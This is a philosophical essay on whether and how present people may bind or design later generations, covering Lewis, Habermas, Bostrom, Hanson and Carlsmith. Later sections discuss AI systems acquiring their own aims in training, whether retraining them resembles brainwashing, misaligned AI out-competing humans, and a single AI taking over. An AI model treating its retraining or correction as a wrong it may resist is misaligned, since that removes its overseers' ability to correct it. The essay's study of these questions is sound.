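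Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the young Russian and his older self are different enough that the older man can't release his wife from her promise, then the younger one was giving away somebody else's inheritance. The wife has also had about twenty years to change, so her promise should have weakened. Parfit accepts that commitments weaken as psychological connections do, and these connections are weaker between generations than within a life, since our successors won't have our memories. His theory therefore supports Jefferson more than it supports a permanent constitution.

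The wife still seems right to refuse, but I think the better reason is that the peasants have a strong claim to the land and the older man's change of heart would hurt them. The same reasoning supports entrenched rights, such as a ban on slavery, that protect people from later majorities. It justifies restricting what successors do to others. The older man can still think the gift was foolish, and anyone who wants him to value equality again will have to persuade him.

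In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now do, including cancer research, political reform and perhaps even writing music. If he is right, much of what people value depends on others being alive later to carry it on.

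That is a strong reason to want successors who care about some of the same things. Whether it supports binding them depends on the project. Cancer researchers who worked only because an old law required it could still find a cure. But a religion whose members attended only to keep their inheritance would have lost most of what its founders hoped to pass on. Projects like the religion need willing successors, so their founders have to persuade people to continue them.

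G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, defended a kind of conservatism in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who loves an old college or an old painting values that particular thing, rather than the amount of value it contains. He accepted that other reasons can outweigh this one, and it doesn't protect injustice, which isn't valuable.

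Cohen's argument supports some laws that bind later generations. A law against demolishing a medieval church restricts later owners, but it also leaves later people a choice that demolition would permanently remove, and they remain free to think the church ugly. The argument is much less useful for preserving a generation's values against its successors, because by 2100 the successors will have valuable customs of their own, and Cohen's reason for keeping what already exists will apply to those customs.

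## C. S. Lewis on a generation that designs its successors' values

Laws and trusts can stop later people from doing what they want, but they don't determine what those people want. C. S. Lewis feared a generation that could determine what its successors want, and he described it in *The Abolition of Man* (1944), a short book based on three lectures he gave in 1943.

The lectures begin with a school textbook that taught pupils that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only talking about his own feelings. Lewis thought pupils would conclude that all value judgements are about the speaker's feelings and that such judgements are unimportant. He believed that some things deserve admiration or contempt whether or not anyone feels it. He thought Greek, Jewish, Christian, Hindu and Chinese thinkers had all agreed on this, and he used the Chinese word *Tao* for the morality they shared.

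This belief shaped his view of teaching. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and fitting to die for his country believed it and lived by it himself. Lewis calls this initiation and compares it to grown birds teaching young birds to fly. Another teacher might think the saying is nonsense but teach it anyway because the country needs soldiers. Lewis calls this conditioning and compares it to a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes they know nothing about.

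Lewis accepted reforming a custom when it conflicts with a principle its defenders consider more basic. A campaigner who told Christian slaveholders that all men are brothers was appealing to such a principle. Lewis objected to reformers who reject traditional morality as a whole, because he thought they had nothing to replace it with. He argued that preserving society is a reason to act only if society ought to be preserved. Instinct can't establish that it ought to be, because instincts conflict and something else has to decide which of them should win.

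### The argument in six steps

Lewis's case against designing later generations runs roughly as follows.

1. Power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Whoever owns aeroplanes or radio stations can refuse to let others use them, or can use them for bombing and propaganda.
2. Some of this power is over people who don't exist yet. Every generation shapes the next one, although the next one also rebels.
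3. One generation may eventually learn to make its descendants want whatever it pleases, through selective breeding, conditioning before birth and a perfected psychology. A few hundred people, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would then rule billions.
4. The Conditioners will regard conscience as something they can manufacture, so conscience can't tell them what kind to manufacture.
5. They will have nothing left to act on except their strongest impulses, which depend on things like heredity, digestion and the weather.
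6. Their rule is therefore tyranny, even if their subjects are happy. Only a morality that binds rulers and ruled alike could make it anything else.

The novelist Ayn Rand attacked the first step in marginal notes that Lewisiana reproduces, calling Lewis a monster for thinking that giving people knowledge means gaining power over them. Joe Carlsmith makes the objection more calmly in *On the abolition of man* (2024), his essay on the book, saying that Lewis treats selling someone a service like bombing them, and that one person's power can grow without anyone else's shrinking. These criticisms are fair, but Lewis's argument still holds because it depends only on the narrower claim that the ability to shape people's minds is power over those people.

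The third step is a forecast that an exact science of the mind will let governments overcome the resistance that defeated most earlier schemes for moulding children. John Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry. Lewis thanked the "beneficent obstinacy" of real mothers, nurses and children for the failure of such schemes. He set his imaginary Conditioners in the thirtieth century, but Carlsmith thinks AI could put people now alive in a similar position. That would require a technical way to make values permanent, which nobody has yet.

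The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose a mother learns exactly how her brain produces love for her children, and someone offers her a pill that would end it. She now knows that her love is a natural process she could switch off, but she will still refuse the pill, because she loves her children and can see what would happen to them if she stopped. Carlsmith answers Lewis similarly. People who could make their descendants love cruelty would decide using the values they have at the time, and because of those values they would choose not to.

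Lewis would say she is confused, since she is relying on her love to judge whether that same love is justified. But he concedes that the textbook's authors hate propaganda even though their philosophy gives them no reason to, which suggests that people can lose the theory and keep the values. He expected such values to fade once people had no theory to support them. Korsgaard's peasant gives that prediction some support, since he would have little reason to obey when unobserved if he thought obedience was merely useful. Values seem most likely to fade when people come to see them only as tools, and much less likely to fade when people still care about them for their own sake.

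### If there is an objective morality

Lewis's argument works differently depending on whether the world has an objective morality, as he believes, or lacks one, as the Conditioners believe. Carlsmith complains that Lewis seldom makes clear which world he is describing.

If objective morality exists and the Conditioners deny it, they may do wrong. They could fix one fragment of morality in their descendants and lose the rest. Carlsmith takes this seriously, although he leans towards thinking that there are no objective moral facts. He doubts them mainly because it's hard to see how anyone could know them, but he notes that mathematics and consciousness raise similar puzzles. He therefore wants people to remain able to discover an objective morality if there is one. This is a good reason for anyone who isn't certain whether objective morality exists to avoid fixing values early.

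Lewis would probably object even if the Conditioners happened to give their descendants exactly the right values. They would still be imposing their own will, because they wouldn't believe they answered to anything beyond it. By the same reasoning, he ought to be happier with AI developers who believe in objective morality, since they could see themselves as old birds teaching young ones to fly.

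Even if a moral belief is true, some ways of spreading it are unacceptable. Carlsmith points out that Christians needn't endorse inquisitions. Most people who believe in moral truth would be appalled if someone held people down and rewired their brains until they saw it. Objective morality therefore isn't enough to prevent tyranny, and the methods people use to change others' values matter whether or not it exists.

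### If there isn't

If no objective morality exists, Lewis's argument gives people very little guidance. He warns that all rule is tyranny without an objective morality, which is a reason to hope that one exists but not evidence that it does. Pretending that one exists wouldn't help either, because, as Carlsmith observes, a tyrant who wrongly believes he has moral authority is still a tyrant, and may be less likely to notice.

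Accepting the argument would also mean condemning far too much. If shaping someone's values without objective backing is tyranny, then the Roman father is a small tyrant whatever he teaches his son, and so are teachers, novelists and friends.

One solution would be to influence people only in ways they would already endorse, by helping them see what follows from the values they have. This works fairly well between adults, but a small child has no settled values. Parents deciding whether to teach their daughter to share can't first find out whether her own values favor selfishness, because there is probably no fact about it yet. Carlsmith describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, and thinks adults remain partly clay too.

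Carlsmith admits that people who don't believe in moral facts face a real difficulty in telling argument from conditioning, since they can't say, as believers can, that argument leads towards the truth and conditioning doesn't. He suggests looking at whether the person consented, understood what was happening and could have walked away, and at how the influence worked. He is happy for others to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but very unhappy at the idea of their editing his neurons.

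These tests work well for adults, but nobody can apply the first three to people who haven't been born. Leaving those people's values alone wouldn't make them any freer to choose, since chance, natural selection and anyone else still trying to influence their values would shape them instead. Carlsmith grants that nature can't oppress anyone in the way a dictator can. But nature also produced smallpox and dementia, and he sees no reason always to prefer its results. The pressure to intervene becomes much stronger if value fragility is true, since even slightly wrong values would then ruin the future.

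### Creating a mind and altering one

Carlsmith thinks Lewis misses the difference between changing someone's values and deciding who will exist. In Carlsmith's thought experiment, a boulder is set to create a person who loves paperclips, but it can be diverted to create a different person, who loves joy and beauty. Diverting it only decides who will exist. Brainwashing would be more like breaking into the paperclip lover's house and rewiring her brain while she slept.

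Carlsmith imagines giving Bill a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, when Bill's creator already knows that he will choose joy. Lewis would say that Bill is a slave. He wrote that a designing generation might give its descendants wonderful machines, but would have "pre-ordained how they are to use them". But Bill can think for as long as he likes, and nobody is threatening him. His brain could be exactly like one that arose by chance, so if freedom depends on a person's mind, body and circumstances, he is as free as anyone else. This is a version of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. If a woman found out that a powerful being had created her because she would pursue her present goals, she would be no less able to quit her job than she was the day before.

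That seems right, but Bill's designer could still have made him unable to question his own values. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that Bill is freer if he can learn where his values came from and reject them. This condition is stricter than Carlsmith's, and it fits the intuition that some designed people would be worse off than others even if nobody restrained them.

The boulder also raises the non-identity problem. Who gets born depends on small details of when people meet and have children, so a large policy will eventually lead to different people being born. Suppose a government persuades parents to choose embryos likely to grow into docile citizens, and many years later one of those citizens complains. With a different policy she would never have existed, and her life is worth living, so the policy hasn't made her worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity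 Problem* quotes an idea from Derek Parfit, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If one accepts this idea, the policy seems not to have wronged her.

Some choices about the future do not affect who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so his victims can say that he harmed them. Editing the genes of a particular embryo is arguably more like the technician's case than like choosing between embryos, because the same child would have existed without the edit.

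If an act could wrong people only by making them worse off, almost any way of designing future people would wrong nobody. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. None has been brainwashed and all are glad to exist, but their gladness is no better evidence that he chose well than the gladness of suffering-maximizers would be. Parfit (2017) concludes in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* that a choice can be wrong even though it is worse for nobody. But his principle compares how well people's lives go, and the copies might live very well, so an objection to creating them has to rest on something besides well-being, such as variety or independence of mind.

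So under Carlsmith's distinction, people who choose their successors are not brainwashing them. But they may still have chosen badly, and they may have had no right to choose for everyone else.

### Training an AI that already has dispositions

People who want to give AI systems human values sometimes say that they are creating Bill and leaving Sally alone. Carlsmith thinks present training methods make this doubtful. Developers start with a large network of numbers rather than writing a finished set of values into an empty machine. They then use gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to those numbers so that the system's behaviour scores better on some measure. At the beginning there is no mind that could object, but the system may acquire aims of its own during training. Further training would then change those aims, which is more like rewiring Sally than creating Bill.

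An influence seems to count as "brainwashing" if it changes values that someone already has, against that person's will, by a route that bypasses their judgement. Rewiring Sally meets all three conditions, and creating Bill meets none. Teaching a toddler to share falls in between, because she has wishes but hardly any values. Late training of an AI clearly bypasses its judgement, since it changes the network directly. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on whether the system has values and a will, which is much harder to establish than how it behaves. Whether the training would wrong the system depends on whether its interests matter morally.

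Shaping a system's values early, before it has any to lose, may not avoid the problem, because developers usually discover their mistakes later and must then alter values the system already has. If they trained the system to welcome correction, its consent would be weak evidence that correction is acceptable, because they would have produced the consent too. This resembles Lewis's worry about the Conditioners, who decide what their subjects' consciences will approve of.

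Even if the charge is accurate, altering a mind may sometimes be justified. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children, and a bystander whose only weapon is a dart that will permanently make the Nazi kind and disloyal to Hitler. He thinks the bystander may fire the dart, and should prefer it to a bullet. The dart is justified because the Nazi is about to commit murder, and his having different values wouldn't be enough. Firing it at a woman who stacks paperclips peacefully in her garden would be harder to justify. By the same reasoning, retraining an AI that would attack people is easier to justify than retraining one that keeps the law but isn't an ideal servant. The comparison is imperfect, because the bystander didn't create the Nazi.

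### Designed defaults and edited genes

In 2015, Regina Rini asked whether people should try to stop moral change, "or even to control it", and she had more modest tools in mind than Lewis did. Besides gene editing, she discussed institutions whose designers make the easy or default choice the one they consider socially valuable. For example, an employer might enrol workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Such a default mostly changes what people do, and anyone who notices it can refuse. It could still affect values over time, because people who have always saved may come to admire saving.

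Gene editing offers no such way out. Rini thinks it might change how much people prefer their own ethnic group and how readily they trust others. One of her readers doubted that this was so new, since universal schooling, the vote and telecommunications had already transformed how people develop their ethics. Engineers can also presumably reverse the edits they make. That gives later generations some protection, but it does little to help someone who has already grown up with the edit. People whose parents had made them more trusting might also see no reason to reverse it.

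In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to parents editing a child's genes to give her traits they prefer. He thinks she may be unable to see herself as the "undivided author" of her own life. Parents who push a daughter towards music have to deal with her as a person, and she can answer back. As an adult, she can decide they were wrong and free herself from much of their influence. She can't contest an edited gene in this way. Habermas also thinks that editing damages equality between generations, because the child can never change places with the people who designed her.

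One reply is that no child chooses her first language, her parents' religion or the stories she hears before she can reason, and that chance already gives her genes she can't change. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas why it should matter to her whether her genes came from chance or a designer. He answered that a designer is responsible for the choice. A daughter who wants to be an athlete can demand to know why her parents gave her a talent for mathematics, but nobody owes her an explanation if she got that talent by chance.

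Habermas is right about responsibility, but having someone to blame doesn't make a person less free. On Carlsmith's account, a designed girl is exactly as free as a girl who got the same brain and body by chance. Habermas could accept this, because his claim is a psychological prediction about how she would see herself, which may be true of some children and false of others. He grants that a child might happily adopt both a talent her parents chose and their hopes for it.

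Habermas has more trouble distinguishing some kinds of upbringing from genetic editing. Parents may drill a future tennis champion before she is old enough to refuse, and the effects may last all her life. He concedes that if such training really is irreversible, it is open to the same criticism as editing. This makes his position more consistent, but it means that his objection applies to any influence a person can't later examine and reject, whether or not it is genetic.

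Read this way, Lewis's objection applies more strongly to designing values than to designing talents. A woman can leave an unwanted gift for mathematics unused, but if her parents made her docile, she has to judge whether docility is good with a docile mind. An upbringing that punishes every doubt can put a child in much the same position without any genetic change.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing severe disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would consent. Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, finds this exception in tension with Habermas's argument that people need an origin outside anyone's control to see themselves as free, because a genetic cure takes that origin away just as an enhancement does. Pugh adds that a mother's diet and health already affect her child before birth.

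Assumed consent is the more useful test, since other people influence almost everyone's origin. It might even allow parents to strengthen a child's ability to weigh reasons, because she could use that ability to reject everything else they hoped to pass on. Habermas would be wary of this too. He points out that a brilliant memory can be a curse to someone who would rather forget, and that parents can't know how any gift will affect their child's future life.

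## Imagined futures in which competition removes what people value

C. S. Lewis and Jürgen Habermas worried about people designing their successors too thoroughly, while Nick Bostrom worries about what happens if competition shapes those successors instead. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which life keeps becoming more complex and intelligent while everything people care about disappears.

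He argues that people can't trust evolution to keep improving things just because it has already produced consciousness, language and reason. Suppose life dies out before producing any thinkers on 99.9% of the planets where it begins. Thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long run of successes, so our own past is weak evidence about the odds. Even if progress so far was almost inevitable, it could stop.

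### Outsourcing and drudgery

Both of Bostrom's futures begin with uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. An upload could copy itself whenever it had a spare computer. Engineers might later learn to take uploads apart and connect pieces of different people's minds.

In the future Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads start renting modules to do what they used to do themselves. An upload first rents a module that is better at arithmetic, then one that is better at writing, and finally one that makes its personal decisions. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking lose business to those who rent. The economy might end up consisting of modules that trade with one another, none of them conscious. Bostrom points out that a company has no feelings beyond those of the people in it. A world of such modules would be like a world of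 very successful companies with no people. He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious and their lives go well.

In the other future, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious but have lost jokes, love, games, art and friendship, because these no longer help anyone get ahead. They spend their lives on repetitive work that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

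One reply is that dancing and joking have always looked useless, and people still do them. Biologists often explain such behaviour as display. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and a good joke shows a quick mind. Bostrom doubts that display would protect much of what people value. Uploads don't need to attract mates in order to reproduce. An auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly, much as lenders read bank statements instead of judging an applicant's suit. And some displays are worthless in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed their property. The auditing point seems strongest, because it applies to friends and business partners as well as mates.

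### How a small handicap becomes decisive

People today are nowhere near maximizing their number of descendants. As Bostrom notes, a man who wanted to do that would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Incomes have risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations, and populations grew slowly partly because children take so long to grow up.

Copying would remove that limit. If an economy doubled every four weeks and its uploads doubled every week, income per upload would fall to an eighth of its starting level in four weeks. A government that guaranteed every upload an income would soon go bankrupt. Unless someone limited copying, incomes would fall until uploads could barely afford to copy themselves.

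Bostrom calls agents who pursue worthwhile lives eudaemonic, from a Greek word for flourishing, and contrasts them with agents who only maximize fitness. Suppose the fitness-maximizers begin as 1% of the population and leave 1% more copies per generation. The ratio between the two groups then has to grow 99-fold before they are equal, and

$$1.01^{n} = 99 \quad\text{gives}\quad n \approx 462$$

With human generations of 30 years, that takes almost 14,000 years. If uploads copy themselves weekly, it takes about nine years. A taste for music that takes up 1% of its owner's working time hardly matters among humans, but it could nearly vanish among uploads within a few decades.

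The eudaemonic agents might go extinct, or their numbers might hold steady while their share of the population shrinks. Bostrom thinks even survival would be a disaster, because fitness-maximizers would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported far more good lives. He also rejects the idea that the winners would deserve what they got, since a plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than mammals, but the result would not be good.

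### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Accurate copying would not be enough to stop fitness-maximizers from arising. Uploads could almost eliminate random copying errors by checking every copy against the original, but this only brings the second term of the Price equation to zero. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves as often as possible and give up their leisure to do it, and selection would still favour them. New fitness-maximizers could also appear when uploads learned new things or combined modules in new ways. A society could rule this out only by banning experiment altogether, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself.

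His preferred solution is to change economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that lead worthwhile lives, so that these minds could compete. It wouldn't need to eliminate all the others. Unconscious robots that owned property might even leave the minds with worthwhile lives better off, if the robots added enough to total wealth.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value fun could pay for it themselves, without a tax. More productive agents may steal from them, openly or by influencing the law. The people who value fun may also change their values over the ages. And if a million people each want worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, too few contribute, because each can see that one contribution makes hardly any difference.

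A single country couldn't use taxes to solve the problem. If it gave up some productivity to protect leisure, rivals that didn't would outgrow it, and selection would operate between countries. It might abandon the policy as soon as it foresaw this, much as Japan gave up its samurai order once foreign competition returned. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because a singleton has no outside competitors.

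Bostrom defines a singleton broadly. It could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government, but also a stable alliance, or even a widely shared moral code that includes ways of enforcing itself. His conclusion therefore amounts to little more than the claim that coordination must extend as far as competition does. His premise that worthwhile lives have lower fitness is easier to dispute, since he says himself that there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve it.

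### The Age of Em

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a world of uploads in much more detail and likes it much better. He calls them ems, short for brain emulations.

Ems are poor for the reason Bostrom gives. *Book Review* (2016), a Slate Star Codex review, gives the example of a company with a thousand programming jobs. The company can copy one brilliant, hard-working programmer a thousand times, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running each copy. Hanson expects this to happen quickly, with almost all wages within a factor of four of hardware costs once about 1,000 scanned people compete for work and engineers have about 1,000 useful ways to tweak a mind.

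Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experienced. Copies made in the morning and ended or retired by evening would do most of the work. But ems needn't suffer hunger, illness or pain, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual places. Hanson's theory is that wealth lets people return to forager values. Ems would be poor again, so their values would be closer to those of farmers, with more respect for hierarchy, religion and hard work and less interest in leisure and variety. He thinks the em world does well when judged by how many creatures find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier.

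Hanson differs from Bostrom mainly in assuming that brains are too complicated for engineers to reorganize beyond a limited set of tweaks. Ems might therefore care less about art, sex or parenting, but they are unlikely to lose the capacity for them. If engineers could rearrange minds freely, nothing in Hanson's economics would rule out the outsourcing Bostrom describes. Hanson's era is also short, so someone could be optimistic about it and still be pessimistic about what follows. He guesses that it would last a year or two by the calendar, although an em running at the typical speed, a thousand times faster than a human, would experience this as one or two thousand years.

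Hanson also assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. That now looks wrong, because AI systems already do much skilled work and nobody can emulate a human brain. Engineers can also retrain AI systems much more freely than Hanson thinks they could alter a scanned brain, so Bostrom's assumptions look more accurate on this point.

Even within the em world, selection might remove more than Hanson expects. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson could answer that such people would be content, and they probably would be, but employers would have picked them for it. Their contentment would be good evidence that their lives were worth living, but it wouldn't do much to show that their world had kept what earlier people valued.

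Attitudes to death could change in the same way. Someone who thinks that deleting a copy kills a person will refuse jobs that last an hour and end in deletion, so employers will copy people who will accept them. Soon almost everyone will be relaxed about deletion, although nobody has changed their mind.

*Book Review* describes a stranger possibility, based on Hanson's book. A company lets one em go on holiday every day. Each morning it makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holidays, which is useful to the company because it makes her work cheerfully. Yet at any moment 99.9% of the company's ems are working, so leisure has almost disappeared.

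### A race to settle space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) had already imagined a harsher competition, in which settlers spread from star to star. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that settlers' values vary, and that whoever reaches an empty star system first keeps it. He then asks what the settlers at the very front would be like after a long time.

Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that can found new colonies. In a simplified form of his model, the number of new colonies it founds is

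$$G = \frac{R}{C\,A}$$

where $R$ is the colony's resources, $C$ is the cost of a seed, and $A$ is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey. A colony with 1,000 units of resources, seeds that cost one unit each and a survival rate of one in 500 founds two new colonies.

That colony could launch sooner, with half the resources, or put up to twice as much into making its seeds faster, and still replace itself. Colonies that do this reach the next systems first, so their descendants take over the front. The process stops only when $G$ has fallen to 1, meaning that a colony at the front launches hundreds of seeds and on average just one succeeds. Settlers who keep anything back for comfort or art fall behind. Eventually the front belongs to settlers who care mainly about staying there, even if nobody who began the expansion was like that.

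Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers who fall behind would inherit their ancestors' tendency to hurry and chase the front instead of building anything lasting.

An agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a message to Wei Dai, Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch cheats grow roughly exponentially with their head start. Hanson (2008) wrote that the kind of people who settle space will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

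Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with very long flights. Ships making such flights could settle the same region in a few generations, so selection would have much less chance to change the settlers' values.

### What would a settler burn for a lead?

Suppose two fronts set out for a galaxy a billion light-years away, one at 0.90 of the speed of light and the other 1% faster, at 0.909. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the slower front takes about 1,111 million years and the faster one about 1,100 million, so the faster front arrives about 11 million years earlier.

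For a settler with no rivals, this lead is worth very little. A star like the sun shines for about 10 billion years, so arriving 11 million years late wastes about 0.1% of its light. Burning more than about a thousandth of the galaxy's resources to avoid the delay would waste more than it saved. But if a rival is coming at 0.90 of the speed of light and the first to arrive keeps everything, the same lead decides who gets the whole galaxy, and it could make sense to burn nearly all of the galaxy's resources to gain it.

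Gaining the lead would take energy. The table gives the kinetic energy per kilogram of ship at different speeds, excluding any fuel needed for slowing down.

| Share of light speed | Million years to travel a billion light-years | Energy per kilogram, relative to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,111 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 1,100 | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 1,010 | 4.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,001 | 17 |
| 0.9999 | 1,000.1 | 54 |

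Gaining the first 11 million years takes only 8% more energy. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 of light speed more than triples the energy and gains less than a million years. With perfect equipment, the energy the sun gives off in one second could accelerate about three million one-tonne ships to 0.90 of light speed, or about 60,000 to 0.9999.

A race for speed might therefore use only a tiny part of a galaxy. Hanson's model shows that settlers at the front would use whatever resources help them stay there, but he doesn't estimate what share of all resources that would be. His title suggests more destruction than he demonstrates. The waste could still be enormous if settlers competed by sending ever more ships or by fighting over each system on arrival.

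### Losses that everyone would pay to avoid

In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether good values could compete even if they had the best possible workers. He thinks people often confuse this with the question of whether human workers could compete with advanced machines. He is sure they couldn't, but more capable workers can still serve human values. For example, parents can hire a guard who is much stronger than they are, and the guard's work still serves their love for their children.

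Competition can leave every competitor worse off than some alternative. Arms races do this, and so would Hanson's race if all the settlers wanted to use the galaxies they won. Imagine two settlers who each hold 100 units of resources and compete for a new galaxy that is also worth 100. Each gets a share of it in proportion to what they burn. If one burns $a$ and the other burns $b$, the first ends up with

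$$100 - a + 100\,\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each settler's best choice, given what the other does, is to burn 25. They split the galaxy and finish with 125 each. If they had agreed to split it without burning anything, they would have had 150 each.

Both settlers would sign that agreement if they could trust each other to keep it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this because better technology may make promises easier to verify and nobody wants the waste. Hanson's point about cheats who slip ahead is a reason to make the agreement before anyone sets off.

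### The strategy-stealing assumption

Carlsmith thinks the other problem is harder. It concerns an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Under this assumption, a similarly sized group of humans could match any strategy that an AI system with bad values might use to gain influence over the distant future, and would gain about as much influence. Someone who wants happy lives and someone who wants paperclips can gather resources in exactly the same way, and differ only in what they finally build.

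Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it, and that even a one-time advantage for the other side could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano shared some of this worry. He was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

Carlsmith adds reasons why good values in particular might be a handicap. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have fragile humans to protect, or may stop to think while others act. He also gives the example of preventing value change, which takes resources that a lineage indifferent to its descendants' values can use for other things. If it takes a lot of resources, competition will favour lineages that don't try.

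His clearest example is a set of values he compares to locusts. A locust wants only to expand and consume as fast as possible, whereas a paperclip-maker wants galaxies so that it can turn them into paperclips. The locust would therefore burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

If one of the two settlers is a locust, it burns all 100 of its units. However much the other settler burns, she gets back less of the new galaxy than she burned, so her best choice is to keep her 100 units and let the locust have the galaxy. If she also burns all 100, she wins half the galaxy but finishes with only 50 units. Copying the locust's strategy means giving up what she wanted the resources for. She can't offer it a deal either, because the locust doesn't regard the burning as a loss.

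A settler who wants to create good lives could do better in a longer race. The expansion of the universe puts most distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has to end. Until then, she could expand as fast as settlers who care only about expansion, and begin building good lives afterwards. Carrying that instruction would add almost nothing to the weight of a ship. This plan works well if expansion uses up only a small part of each galaxy, as the energy figures suggest it might, but badly if settlers have to use most of what they win on the next fight.

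Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he chose the locusts' values to make agreement impossible, and competition may never produce anything quite like them. But he thinks competition pushes in that direction, because anyone who comes to value growth for its own sake gains a small advantage over those who still want it only as a means.

### How bad would the locusts be?

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defending territory in space is easier than attacking it, and so expects unchecked locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20%. The commenter gives no reason for the 80%, and another reader asked for one. The 20% also doesn't seem to follow from it. Easy defence would let the settler keep her original 100 units, but it wouldn't win her the new galaxy. If most of the reachable universe is unclaimed when the race begins,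 locusts could take nearly all of it without attacking anyone. Bostrom had this kind of loss in mind when he said that surviving as a shrinking minority would still be a disaster.

Locusts might also be less empty than their name suggests, and Carlsmith came to regret the name. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another, so he expects them to be extremely intelligent. If every mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might cooperate when it benefited them. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and he doubts that competition would make anyone kind to the weak, because locusts might need help only from other strong locusts.

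An audience member suggested that competition rewards goodness, since companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever can pay, and that two unconscious machines, one making staples and the other paperclips, could trade very efficiently and both get exactly what they wanted. This is a good answer for anyone who cares about conscious lives, but it has less force for someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters, whoever or whatever has them.

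### The cost of stopping them

Preventing a locust future would probably require forbidding anyone to create agents with such values, and perhaps limiting reproduction, weapons and settlement. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A power strong enough to enforce such limits might turn totalitarian, or become incompetent and stagnant, as monopolies often do. Bostrom similarly warns that his own proposal, a singleton, would make it easier for an oppressive regime to become global and permanent. Hanson notes that strict worldwide limits on copying could prevent the em world, but only with strong surveillance.

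Controlling competition at home might also leave people defenceless against alien locusts. Carlsmith accepts that a civilization that had restrained its own growth would probably lose to a fully grown alien one. He isn't very worried, because he thinks the simplest explanation for the absence of visible aliens is that life is extremely rare.

He concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least over locust-like values, despite the dangers. I think it would be better to start with narrower rules, because nobody knows whether living worthwhile lives is a competitive handicap, whether space favours defenders, or how much of a galaxy's resources a race to settle it would burn. An agreement about who may claim empty star systems would help if the settlers turned out to be ordinary, and it would give them grounds to act together if locusts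 appeared.

There may be time to reach an agreement, because in Hanson's model, settlers who want to stay at the front gain by waiting at home while their economy is still growing fast, since a later launch can carry far more seeds. But catching anyone who slips ahead becomes exponentially harder, so even a narrow agreement would need someone to watch every possible launch site, and missing a single ship of locust-like settlers could be enough to defeat it.

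## AI systems as descendants

The settlers in Robin Hanson's race for space would be humanity's descendants, even if they no longer cared about anything people value today. Hanson counts AI systems as descendants too. He thinks people who fear AI are mostly afraid of how any descendants will turn out.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson set out the argument in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had convinced many people that powerful AI was close. It rests on the same premises as his general forecast: human culture is very plastic, values change along with technology and the economy, and that change is about to speed up enormously. He infers that our descendants will soon differ greatly from us even if nobody builds advanced AI. He adds that some of us may still be alive then, and that they will be more powerful than we are. Since this is most of what people fear from AI, he concludes that fear of AI is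 mostly fear of the future.

Hanson had made a similar point in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*. He quoted a warning that people couldn't bargain with advanced machines, because the machines could more efficiently produce anything people had to offer. He then replaced the words for machines with "descendants", and the warning still made sense.

Hanson admits that the disaster his critics fear, in which one AI system suddenly improves itself and takes over, differs from this default future in three ways. Engineers would make the new minds out of metal and mathematics, change would come much faster, and a single system would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it no longer needed. He doubts that the material matters and finds such sudden change implausible.

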